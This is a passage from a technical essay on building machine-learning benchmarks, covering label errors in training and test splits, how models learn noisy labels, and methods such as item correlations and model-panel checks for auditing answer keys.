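The top two systems in each group traded places, but this is weak evidence by itself because they were within about two points of each other. The average also gives every relation equal weight, although four relations had three or fewer confirmed sentences. The drop of 14 to 16 points for the first four systems is much clearer.

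Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) found a larger reversal in *Manual Evaluation Matters*. They had four annotators label each of 9,744 NYT10 test sentences without seeing the automatic labels. The automatic labels were right for only 47.1% of the pairs of names. The system RESIDE beat another system, BGWA, by 33.4 to 31.0 on the automatic labels but lost by 35.8 to 47.8 on the human ones. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. Gao and colleagues suspect that both systems relied too heavily on the types of things the names referred to.

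The choice of sentences could explain part of this reversal, because 96% of those in the automatic test split had no relation, compared with 32% in the human one. The team therefore compared two other systems on the same items. A system based on BERT led on its most confident predictions under the automatic labels but trailed under the human ones. Many of its errors were true facts that the sentence did not state. For example, it inferred that Arthur Schnitzler was born in Vienna from a sentence about him writing a story set there. The automatic test labels contain the same mistake, so this answer would count as correct under them.

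When one program labels both splits, a model can learn the program's mistakes from the training split and earn points for repeating them on the test split. Human labels on the test split prevent this, even if the training split stays as it is. The main objection to checking test items is that random errors don't change the expected ranking of models, so a builder who only wants a ranking could save money by using a large unchecked test split. That argument doesn't apply to errors that models can learn from the training data.

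NYT-H only partly achieves this, as Gao and colleagues point out. Annotators could accept or reject the program's relation but could not name a different one, and the test split leaves out every sentence the program had labeled as having no relation. These "no relation" labels are often wrong because the database is incomplete. *Active Testing* (2020) sampled 400 pairs of names from the NYT10 test split and found that 35 of them had a relation the program had missed. NYT-H therefore cannot measure whether a system finds facts missing from the database.

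### Overlap between the splits

A model can answer a test item from memory if the training split contains the same item or a close copy. This is likely when a program generates the items, because it reuses the same material. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined bAbI, an older set of program-generated reading tasks. In one task, 23.2% of the test items also appeared in the training split. In another, 80.2% of the test items matched a training item in both the question and the sentences needed to answer it.

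Near-duplicates shared between training and test data can raise scores substantially. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) removed near-duplicates from six datasets of images made from malicious software. Accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial overlap and did not change measurably on the other two. The drop came from test images that had a copy in the training set, not from the smaller size of the training set. The effect may differ in text datasets, but the cause would be the same.

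Removing exact copies of whole items is not enough for wikiHow, because the same goal can be the correct answer in one item and a distractor in another. Zhang and colleagues removed every training item that shared any part with a test item, which eliminated many training items. They also released a second goal inference test split with 1,122 items instead of 1,703, and its training split has 54,008 more items. Each extra test item therefore meant about 93 fewer training items, presumably because the program makes a separate item from every step of an article.

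Other datasets need different rules for separating training and test data. Putta and colleagues randomly kept one claim from each pair of a supported claim and its negation, so the two could not end up in different splits. That rule alone would still allow different claims about the same court case to appear in different splits. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) divides its questions about recent news by date. Its first release used events from May to September 2025 for training, October for development, and November and December for testing. Humans checked 200 of the 340 test questions.

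### A test split that is easier than the training pool

If only the test items have to pass a vote, the test split will have fewer hard items than the training split, as well as fewer faulty ones. The second wikiHow release contains the items on which exactly two of three workers chose the keyed answer, so it can be used to estimate the effect on scores. RoBERTa scored 82.0% on the goal inference items where all three workers chose the keyed answer and 62.3% on those where two did. It would have scored about 74% on a test split with both kinds, and probably less if the split had also included items where only one worker or none did.

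The paper lists the workers' accuracy on the second release as 67% for all three tasks. That figure only reflects the selection rule, so RoBERTa's 78.9% on the step inference items does not show that the model outperformed people.

The splits can also differ in their sources. ReCoRD's training questions all come from articles that anyone could download with a public script. The team worried that people might use the script to look up test answers, so it took 70% of the development and test questions from newly collected articles. Different software marked the names in the two collections. A model may therefore score lower on the test split than on held-out training questions because of the new source rather than poor reading comprehension.

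### Choosing a model on noisy development data

Builders often set aside part of the unchecked training data as the development split. NYT-H used a random 10% of its training set. If both parts contain the same systematic label errors, developers will tend to choose the model version that has best learned those errors.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested several methods for training on automatic labels, such as those from keyword rules, on eight text datasets. They chose each method's settings using a clean development split, using an automatically labeled one, or at random. Models tuned on the clean split were more accurate than the automatic labels. Models tuned on the automatically labeled split were barely more accurate than those labels, and no better than models with random settings. For most datasets, a clean split of about 30 examples per class, or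 200 sentences for tasks that label names within a sentence, gave most of the benefit.

Noisy development data can work in other cases. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 35 datasets labeled by crowd workers, and found that developers could choose good settings using only the workers' labels. The difference is probably that individual workers make different mistakes, while a keyword rule makes the same mistake in both splits. Herde and colleagues also cite earlier research in which development scores stayed reliable under some simple kinds of noise but were misleading when the errors were systematic and concentrated in one area.

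A builder without a clean development split may also be tempted to tune models on the test items. Zhang and colleagues report that they tuned their models' settings by cross-validation on the benchmarks, which probably made the scores a little too high. They could have avoided this for goal inference by holding back 200 of the 1,703 checked items, though the test scores would have been slightly less precise. Some earlier work on NYT10, which had no public development split, also tuned on the test data.

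### Reporting how each split was checked

The files for a checked split and an unchecked one usually look the same, so users depend on the documentation to tell them apart. Someone who uses a few thousand items from the wikiHow training split for development will get lower scores than on the official test split, and could easily mistake the difference for a fault in the model.

For each split, the builder should state where the items came from, how many people checked each one, what the checkers saw, what rule decided whether an item passed, and how many items there were before and after checking. For example, the wikiHow vote counts for step inference add up to 4,144 items, although the team sampled 4,800, and the other 656 are unaccounted for in the paper. The pass rate is 54% if the total is 4,144 and 47% if it is 4,800. Releasing every vote, including those on rejected items, would let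 users calculate such figures and try a different rule.

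## What noisy training labels do to a model

RoBERTa did well on the checked wikiHow test splits even though many of its training items had doubtful labels. Neural networks can do this because of the order in which they learn.

### Shared patterns first, odd labels later

Training adjusts a model after each small batch of examples. Suppose a batch contains 20 steps from golf articles, 17 with the key "Play Golf" and three with wrong keys, each naming a different activity. The 17 correct items all push the model in much the same direction, while the three wrong ones push in different directions and partly cancel out. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives this as the reason shared patterns dominate early training. Once the model answers the 17 correctly, they cause little further adjustment. Most of the remaining error comes from the three mislabeled items, which the model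 can only memorize one at a time.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks that classify images learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, traced the same order in a small language model that they trained from scratch to add four-digit numbers. They gave wrong answers for 5% of the 40,000 training sums, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. After 4,000 training steps, the model got the first digit of the answer right for nearly all of these sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to reproduce the wrong answers. By the end it had memorized nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

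Networks can tolerate many random label errors if they have enough data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled image of a handwritten digit. The correct digit then made up about 11 of every 101 labels, and each wrong digit about 10. A network trained on this data still recognized 91% of the test images. But the number of correct labels needed to reach 90% rose with the noise, from about 2,000 with 10 random labels per correct one to about 10,000 with 50.

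The network also performed well when the errors favored particular digits, until the most common wrong digit was about as frequent as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for errors spread evenly across the wrong labels. With *K* possible labels and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. This limit is 50% for two labels and 75% for four. At the limit, the right label is no more common than each wrong one.

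Systematic errors can exceed that limit for one kind of item even when the overall error rate is low. Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, labeled names in Estonian text by matching words against lists from Wikidata. "Tartu" is both a city and a person's name. If the program always labels it as a person, the error is consistent, and a model can learn it as early as any correct rule. The simplest version of the program correctly labeled only 18% of the names, so most names had the wrong label, and labeling more text the same way would not have changed that.

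### Real and simulated errors in NoiseBench

Many experiments on label noise use a program to corrupt clean labels at random. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) instead uses mistakes that people and programs really made. The task is named entity recognition, which means marking the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person or organization. The dataset has one clean set of labels and six faulty sets for the same 5,885 English news sentences.

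For each faulty set, the team also simulated a matching one, keeping the rate at which each type of label turned into each other type but choosing the affected words at random. The team then trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model, on every version and tested it on 3,427 sentences with clean labels. The noise level in the table is 100 minus the F1 score of the training labels themselves.

| Source of the training labels | Real noise level | F1 after real noise | Simulated noise level | F1 after simulated noise |
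|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (the dataset's original labels) | 5.5% | 89.8 | 5.9% | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, right if any worker was right | 15.3% | 86.7 | 17.9% | 88.9 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 41.3% | 72.4 |
| Distant supervision | 31.3% | 70.8 | 39.2% | 74.5 |
| Weak supervision (a vote among 16 rules, lists and models) | 40.4% | 65.9 | 41.2% | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 47.2% | 68.6 |

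Training on clean labels gave an F1 of 94.0. Real errors did more harm than simulated ones in five of the six cases, all but weak supervision, and the average difference was 2.5 points. The difference would probably be larger at equal noise levels, because the team matched the two versions word by word, which left more wrong names in the simulated sets, especially for distant supervision.

The difference between real and simulated errors is clearest in the experts' labels. Their real errors lowered the model's score by 4.2 points, while a similar number of simulated errors lowered it by 0.3. In about three-quarters of their mistakes, the experts marked the name correctly but gave it the wrong type. If they made the same mistake with similar names, the model could learn it and repeat it on the test.

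The two kinds of error also affected training differently. With simulated errors, the model at first agreed more with the clean labels than with the faulty ones it was training on, as in the addition experiment. With real errors, it fitted the faulty labels from the start. Real errors contain patterns too, so this is consistent with the idea that networks learn patterns first.

Merdjanovska and colleagues then tried six training methods designed to tolerate noise. Averaged over the six faulty sets, their F1 scores ranged from 70.6 to 76.0, against 74.4 for ordinary training. Some of these methods try to delay memorization. Even stopping training at the best moment, which the team found from the test scores, gave only 75.1.

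Training on only the error-free sentences gave 84.7. For distant supervision, it raised F1 from 70.8 to 83.1, despite the smaller training set. These scores are an upper limit, since a builder doesn't know in advance which sentences are free of errors. Confident learning, one of the six methods, uses a model's predictions to identify and drop labels that are likely to be wrong. A model that has learned the errors has difficulty detecting them, and the method scored 74.3, no better than keeping every label.

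### Paying people to relabel likely errors

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, had a model choose the suspicious labels but took the new labels from people. They compared several ways to spend 12,000 crowd labels on training data, which they simulated by drawing from datasets with several labels per item. Their own method had four steps:

1. Label 10,000 items once each.
2. Train a model on them, stopping when its score on the development split no longer improves.
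3. Pick the 1,000 items whose labels fit the model's predictions worst, collect two more labels for each, and take the majority of the three.
4. Continue training on the 1,000 relabeled items and the other 9,000.

The alternatives were to label 12,000 items once, to label 4,000 items three times and take a majority vote, and to label 12,000 items once and use one of four noise-tolerant training methods. The four tasks were detecting offensive posts, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, and finding answers in news articles. The table shows average scores across up to three models of different sizes. Its last row uses each dataset's final labels for all 12,000 items, which exceeds the budget.

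| Use of the labels | Offensive posts | Sentence pairs | Sentiment | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 items, majority of three | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 12,000 items, one label | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| One label, best noise-tolerant method | 81.8 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 28.6 |
| 10,000 items, 1,000 relabeled | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |
| 12,000 items, final labels | 82.0 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 30.1 |

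Majority vote performed worst on every task and with every model. Labeling a new item helped more than adding a second or third label to an already labeled one, much as Dorner and Hardt found for ranking models on a test split.

Relabeling beat single labels on all four tasks, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The standard deviation between repeated runs was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on news questions, so none of these gains is convincing alone. The comparison with random choice is better evidence. When Chen and colleagues relabeled 1,000 random items instead, the model they tested did worse on every task than with single labels alone. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels that their method picked were wrong. Another selection method was right only 19% of the time and improved results on none of the tasks.

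The method looks for labels to which the model assigns a low probability, so it suits isolated mistakes. If a program has trained the model to rule out "Play Drums" for "practice swings", the model will not assign the wrong label a low probability, and the method will miss it. A builder should therefore also spend some of the relabeling budget on randomly chosen items.

### Three budget regimes

A builder may also be able to choose between a few good labels and many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on questions with two possible answers. They priced a correct label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10. A small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, produced the cheap labels. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

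The table shows the best mixture at five budgets, averaged over three tasks.

| Budget | Cheap labels, as a share of all labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With very little money, the builder can't buy enough correct labels to teach the model the task, so it is best to buy only cheap ones. With a large budget, it is best to buy only correct labels. In between, it is best to buy both, so that the model learns what it can from the cheap labels and improves on that with the correct ones. At $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, which splits the money about evenly. At $1,025, only about 4% of the money goes to cheap labels, which is close to buying correct labels alone. In a chart that averages five tasks, Mallen and Belrose class $1,025 as a budget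 where correct labels alone are best.

The dollar amounts are invented, and the small model first had to learn each task from 8,000 correct labels. The boundaries between regimes also depend on the model. Larger models needed fewer correct labels, and GPT-4o mini, from 2024, reached 92% on a two-answer version of the exam benchmark MMLU with the minimum of ten training examples. A builder should expect the regimes to come in the same order, but at different budgets.

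When a program makes the training items, producing noisy labels takes almost no work, and the builder can train on all of them first and then on a small checked set. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried this order on the six noisy training sets of NoiseBench. Further training on a small amount of clean data raised the average F1 from 74.4 to 80.8, a larger gain than any of the noise-tolerant methods produced.

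### Where training noise still matters

Most benchmark scores now come from general models that have not trained on the benchmark's training split, so errors in that split hardly affect the scores. At most, the model sees a few worked examples in its prompt, and even these may not need correct labels. When Mallen and Belrose combined prompting with training, label quality mattered a lot in the training data but made little difference in the prompt. If a benchmark's builder expects people to use it only in this way, a few hundred checked examples may be more useful than a large noisy training split.

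Training labels still matter when developers fine-tune a model for one task. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers flipped some of the labels in a set of positive and negative reviews. Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from 2024, scored 94.4% after training on the original labels, 90.7% with 20% of them flipped, 81.6% with 30% and 57.7% with 40%. The increasingly steep drop is unsurprising, since at 40% noise a two-way label is worth only about a twenty-fifth of a clean one. Llama 2 7B fell only to 85.1% at 40%. It also did slightly better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, which suggests that single runs can differ by a point or more. Typing errors in the reviews lowered scores by less than half a point.

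Many training splits are now also used to generate rewards automatically. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, and a program rewards those that match the answer key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that if the key is wrong and the model never gives that wrong answer, no answer earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model sometimes gives the wrong answer, training makes the mistake more frequent.

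Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems after replacing some of the answer keys with text that the model was unlikely to produce. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with 10% of the keys replaced and 36.1% with half of them replaced. In a similar run with half the keys wrong, the model at first improved equally on problems with right and wrong keys, then fell behind on those with wrong keys. To correct for this, the team replaced a key with the model's own most common answer once that answer had stayed the same and was becoming more frequent. With half the keys initially replaced, this raised the average score to 44.9%. The method also risks overwriting correct keys where the model is consistently mistaken.

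Some earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong keys from one such study and found that 8 were right. Some of those problems had more than one valid answer. After they removed the correct keys they could find, about 16% of the set, training on the rest gave accuracy 8.5% to 10% lower than training on correct keys. This was no better than rewarding the model only for formatting its answer correctly. The wrong keys were the model's own earlier mistakes, which it could easily repeat.

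Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real errors, using 600 questions from the training split of BIRD, in which a model translates questions into database queries. They found and corrected faults in 372 of the questions (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected questions. Accuracy on a corrected test set was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the originals. An algorithm designed for noisy rewards did not consistently help. On the mathematics problems, none of the five algorithms they tried made up for the noise.

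The argument for leaving training data unchecked depends on having enough items for the errors to average out. A training set of 600 or 800 items is too small for that, and checking one costs no more than checking a small test split.

### Cleaning the training and test splits of HH-RLHF

Preference data records which of two responses to a conversation a person preferred, and developers use it to train models to give better responses. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (July 2026), Song, Watson and colleagues separately cleaned the training and test splits of one such dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and tested combinations of cleaned and uncleaned splits.

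To find errors, the researchers measured the probability a language model assigned to each recorded preference, first on its own and then after a similar conversation with its label was added to the prompt. They flagged the roughly 5% of pairs with the most unusual changes in probability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most. It identified 3,873 flawed records among 160,800 training pairs and 191 among 8,552 test pairs.

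The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on four versions of the training split. The table shows how often each model favored the response labeled as better in the test data.

| Training split | Original test split | Test errors removed | Test errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 68.45% | 69.19% | 69.18% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.53% | 69.57% |
| All flagged pairs deleted | 68.79% | 69.67% | 69.71% |
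| Errors reversed, or deleted if both responses were bad | 68.96% | 69.76% | 69.77% |

In the last column, repairing the training errors raised accuracy by 0.59 points. In the top row, fixing the test errors raised the same model's score by 0.73 points. On the original test split, the training repair seems to raise accuracy by only 0.51 points, so the test errors made its benefit look about a seventh smaller.

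These differences are small. The 0.59 points correspond to about 50 test pairs, and the team trained only one model from scratch on each version. The team also reports a 3.5-point gain on the 142 test pairs whose labels it reversed, but that is only five pairs. Some further runs, which continued from a shared checkpoint late in training, do support the direction of the result.

The repair also covered only roughly one in six of the estimated errors in the training split. Gemini flagged 14.9% of randomly chosen training pairs when it checked them in the same way, a rate that would mean about 24,000 errors in the whole split. A full repair might therefore change the scores much more.

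It is less certain that the original labels were wrong. No person rechecked them, and all three language models the team eventually used agreed on only 38 of the 191 supposed test errors. If Qwen and Gemini tend to choose the same labels where people would choose differently, changing the test labels to match Gemini's will raise Qwen's score even when the original labels were right. The 0.73 points may partly measure this agreement between models.

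The repair made so little difference partly because the model had mostly failed to learn the errors. By the end of training on the uncleaned data, it agreed with only 41% of the flawed labels, compared with 71% of the labels in a clean sample. But the search targeted labels that contradicted those of similar conversations, which are the errors least likely to form a pattern. If the labelers had consistently preferred longer answers, for example, the labels of similar conversations would have agreed with each other, and the search could easily have missed the errors.

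### Testing whether a training set needs cleaning

The harm varies too much between datasets for any single noise level to serve as a limit. A builder can measure it directly:

1. Have people check a sample of training items in the same way as the test items, and record the type of each fault. Hedderich and colleagues show that drawing a fixed number of items from each category usually gives a better picture of the errors than drawing from the whole set at random. If *n* items from a category have an error rate of *e*, the standard error is √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*), or 4 percentage points for 100 items at 20%.
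2. Clean part of the training set. Train one model on all the original data, one on the cleaned part alone, and one on the same items as they were before cleaning, including any that the check removed.
3. Choose the settings on checked development items, and repeat each run several times with different random starting points.
4. Score all the models on the clean test split, both overall and for each category from the first step.

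The third model separates the effect of cleaning from the effect of having less data. If the model trained on the cleaned part does better than the one trained on the same part uncleaned, but worse than the one trained on the full set, the errors do harm, but the benefit of the extra data is greater. The builder can then train on everything first and finish with the cleaned part. If the model trained on all the data does badly in only one category, the errors there probably follow a pattern, and people should relabel that category before anyone generates more of it.

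The test split has to be large enough to show the difference. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 test items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a gap of less than 2 points could easily be luck.

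## Finding and repairing errors in the checked test set

Some faulty items remain in a test split after workers have checked it. They matter little while models make many mistakes of their own, but they matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answer keys on a four-option test are wrong and a model truly answers 99% of the items correctly. The model loses 0.95 percentage points through its own mistakes on items with right keys, and about 4.98 points on items with wrong keys, where its answer almost never matches the key. Wrong keys then account for about 84% of its recorded errors.

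The table applies the earlier formula for observed accuracy, adapted to four options, to models of different strength.

| True accuracy | Score on the test | Share of recorded errors caused by wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 20% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

A reader who took the last score at face value would think the model fails six times as often as it does. A perfect model would score 95% on this test. A model that scored 97% would have to match at least 20 of every 50 wrong answer keys, which would suggest that it had seen the answers or made the same mistakes as the test's builder.

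### Measuring the error rate

To find out how many faulty items remain, the builder needs a random sample and people who had no part in making or checking the test:

1. Draw items at random from the finished test split.
2. Have two experts answer each item separately, without seeing the key, and mark any other option they could defend.
3. Show them the key, and have them decide together whether the item is faulty and in what way.
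4. Report the number of faulty items, the size of the sample and an interval for the rate.

If *p* is the faulty share in a sample of *n* items, the Wilson interval, which works well for small shares, runs between

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten faulty items in 200 give a rate of 5%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 9%. That is enough to tell a fairly clean test from a bad one, but not to tell 4% from 7%. With 50 faulty items in 1,000, the interval narrows to between 3.8% and 6.5%. Even a sample of 200 with no faults is compatible with a rate of almost 2%.

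*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) took this approach to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Its reviewers read a random sample of questions from each subject and found faults including answer keys copied wrongly from the source and questions with missing context. To get an overall error rate from such a sample, the builder has to weight each subject's error rate by its number of questions.

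A random audit is a slow way to find individual errors. If 5% of items are faulty, experts read an average of 20 to find each one. Builders therefore also search where errors are likely, but such a search cannot give the overall error rate. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 of the 1,082 entries in a test about long documents such as financial reports. The search started with one system's confident answers that had been marked wrong. Many of these were correct, or at least as defensible as the answer key.

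The 106 corrections cover 9.8% of the test, but Zhang says the overall error rate remains unmeasured. This kind of search misses any wrong key that matches the system's answer. The audit of counting and listing questions was also incomplete. On about 95 of those questions, a capable system's answer differs from the key, but Zhang could not prove the key wrong. If all 95 keys were wrong, the error rate would be nearly 19%.

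A builder can combine the two approaches by reviewing every flagged item and a random sample of the others. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and reviewers find faults in 60 of the 100 flagged items and in 4 of 200 sampled from the other 900. The 2% fault rate in the sample implies about 18 faulty items among the 900, so the estimated total is 78. Allowing for sampling error in the unflagged items, the interval for the total is about 67 to 105.

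### Searching for individual errors

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to search for label errors in the test sets of ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. The method requires predictions for each item from a model that was not trained on that item. It uses these to estimate how many items of each true class carry each wrong label, such as how many pictures of crabs are labelled "lobster". It adds up these estimates and flags that many items, starting with those where the predicted probability of another label most exceeds that of the recorded one.

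Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. Each worker chose the recorded label, the model's label, both or neither. On average they confirmed 51% of the flags, which put the error rate across the ten datasets at 3.3% or more. The share confirmed ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. A flag counted as confirmed unless at least three workers chose the recorded label. This rule favored finding errors, since five people answering at random would have confirmed about 90% of the flags.

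Like Dawid and Skene's method, confident learning does not directly suit multiple-choice questions whose options change from one question to the next. For these, an auditor can instead compare how strong and weak models answer each question. Suppose 80 models have answered a question. If 36 of the 40 strongest match the answer key and 20 of the 40 weakest do, the stronger models do better, as expected. If only 10 of the strongest match it while 20 of the weakest still do, the auditor should recheck the key.

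In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test. They assume that a model's total score captures everything relevant about its ability, *θ*. This implies that the chance of a correct answer is σ(*θ* − *z*), where *z* is the item's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Since that chance rises with ability on every item, models that get one item right should be more likely to get any other right. An expert then reviews the items whose average correlation with the rest is low or negative.

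Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of the items reviewed in a benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems from 2021, the reviewer found 16 faulty items that an earlier human revision had missed. Many of the faults were in the scoring program, which in one case accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Workers who check only questions and answer keys will never see such faults, so a builder should also run real model answers through the scoring program before release.

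Repairing faulty questions can change a ranking considerably when models have similar scores. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, ranked third from last on GSM8K before a revision and second after it. About 5% of the questions were faulty, and strong models' scores can easily differ by less than that.

Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with results from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which a new benchmark rarely has. The method can also flag a sound item if it needs a different skill from the others. None of the statistics they tried found every faulty item.

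Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a more flexible curve to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. The chance that a model matches the key is

*c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, and an arbitrarily strong one with probability *d*. They fitted each item once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, and the method flags the item.

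It flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabeled. These verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models, so they measure agreement with models more than with people. Even at 3%, the roughly 18,300 unflagged items contain about 550 faulty ones, compared with about 710 among the flagged items.

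Land and Bikel did almost as well with a much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models' answers differed from the key. Of the top 200 items, 91.5% were mislabeled. The fitted curves also lose their advantage when there are few models. Their precision on the top 100 items fell from 98% with the full panel to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven, compared with 75% for simple counting with seven. A benchmark builder with only a handful of models can therefore use simple counting instead.

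Correlations and curves both depend on models giving different results, so neither can assess an item that every model gets wrong, though such an item is itself a sign that the key may be wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. Of the 63, the models' shared answer was right on 61, one question had no fully correct option, and on the remaining one the experts chose a different answer.

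Flagging a key only when all twelve models disagreed with it gave few false alarms there but missed most of the errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* had already corrected 85 of the keys, and this rule caught only 34 of them.

A check that raises few false alarms on MMLU may raise more on a harder test, where models more often make the same mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight model answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, their answer contradicted the published key 13% to 22% of the time on three question sets and 79% of the time on the most difficult one, though some of those keys may be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) studied questions about images and found that when two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected by chance.

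| Method | Who judged the flags | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, ten datasets (Northcutt and colleagues) | Five crowd workers per item | 51% confirmed on average |
| Correlations between items, nine benchmarks (Truong and colleagues) | Experts | Up to 84% of the top 50 faulty |
| Fitted curves, seven benchmarks (Land and Bikel) | GPT-5.4 | 81% of all flagged items mislabeled or subjective |
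| Twelve models against the key, MMLU (EconoTimes) | Researchers and earlier expert review | 63 of 69 keys wrong |

### Keeping models from rewriting the key

All these methods use models' answers to search for errors. A fair objection is that corrections will shift the answer keys toward the models' answers, and that models will then score well partly because their answers influenced the keys.

This can happen even if every correction is right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong. Strong models answer 30 of those items correctly but give the same wrong answer as the key on the other 20. A model that also gets all 950 correctly keyed items right has a true accuracy of 98%, but scores 97% on the original test. The audit checks only items where the models' answers differ from the key, so it corrects 30 keys and misses the other 20. The same model now scores 100%, which is two points above its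 true accuracy, while its original score was one point below.

Models can make the same mistake because they share instructions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four models searched company filings for a certain kind of debt condition. About one in twenty of the filings that all four marked as lacking the condition actually contained it. All 16 misses that the study examined came from rules the models shared, such as which part of the text to read.

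Models also raise convincing false alarms. In November 2026, a widely shared analysis used Claude Opus 5.5 to list 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, reports that experts quickly recognized many of these as the model's own errors. A benchmark builder who accepted such a list without review would replace correct answers with wrong ones.

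The main safeguard is to have people decide on the correct answer without seeing either the original key or the proposed correction. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* for MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. For the original keys, GPT-4 had extracted the facts and scripts had done the arithmetic. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate all 1,047 test answers five times without seeing the keys. At least four runs agreed, or nearly agreed, on 887 items. For 286 of these, the new answer either differed from the key by more than 5% or stated that the note did not allow a calculation. From this, the team estimates that at least 27% of the keys are wrong or impossible to calculate.

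Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed items, with one physician per item and most items done blind. Gemini's answers matched the physicians' on 37 items (74%, interval 60% to 84%), while the original keys matched on 10 (20%, interval 11% to 33%). The keys were clearly unreliable, but the 27% figure is less certain. If physicians rejected 80% of all 286 disputed keys, as they did in this sample, the figure would be about 22%. It could also be higher, because the 160 items on which the runs disagreed remain unresolved and are probably harder. An earlier review by clinicians had recommended removing 10.3% of the items.

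The physicians saw no items on which Gemini and the original key agreed. Including some would have shown how often a physician disagrees with an undisputed key, and so how many errors shared by Gemini and the key remain. An auditor should mix such control items with the flagged ones without telling the experts which are which. If the experts reject the key on 60% of flagged items and 10% of controls, either many of the control items have wrong keys or the experts are making mistakes, and a second expert can find out which.

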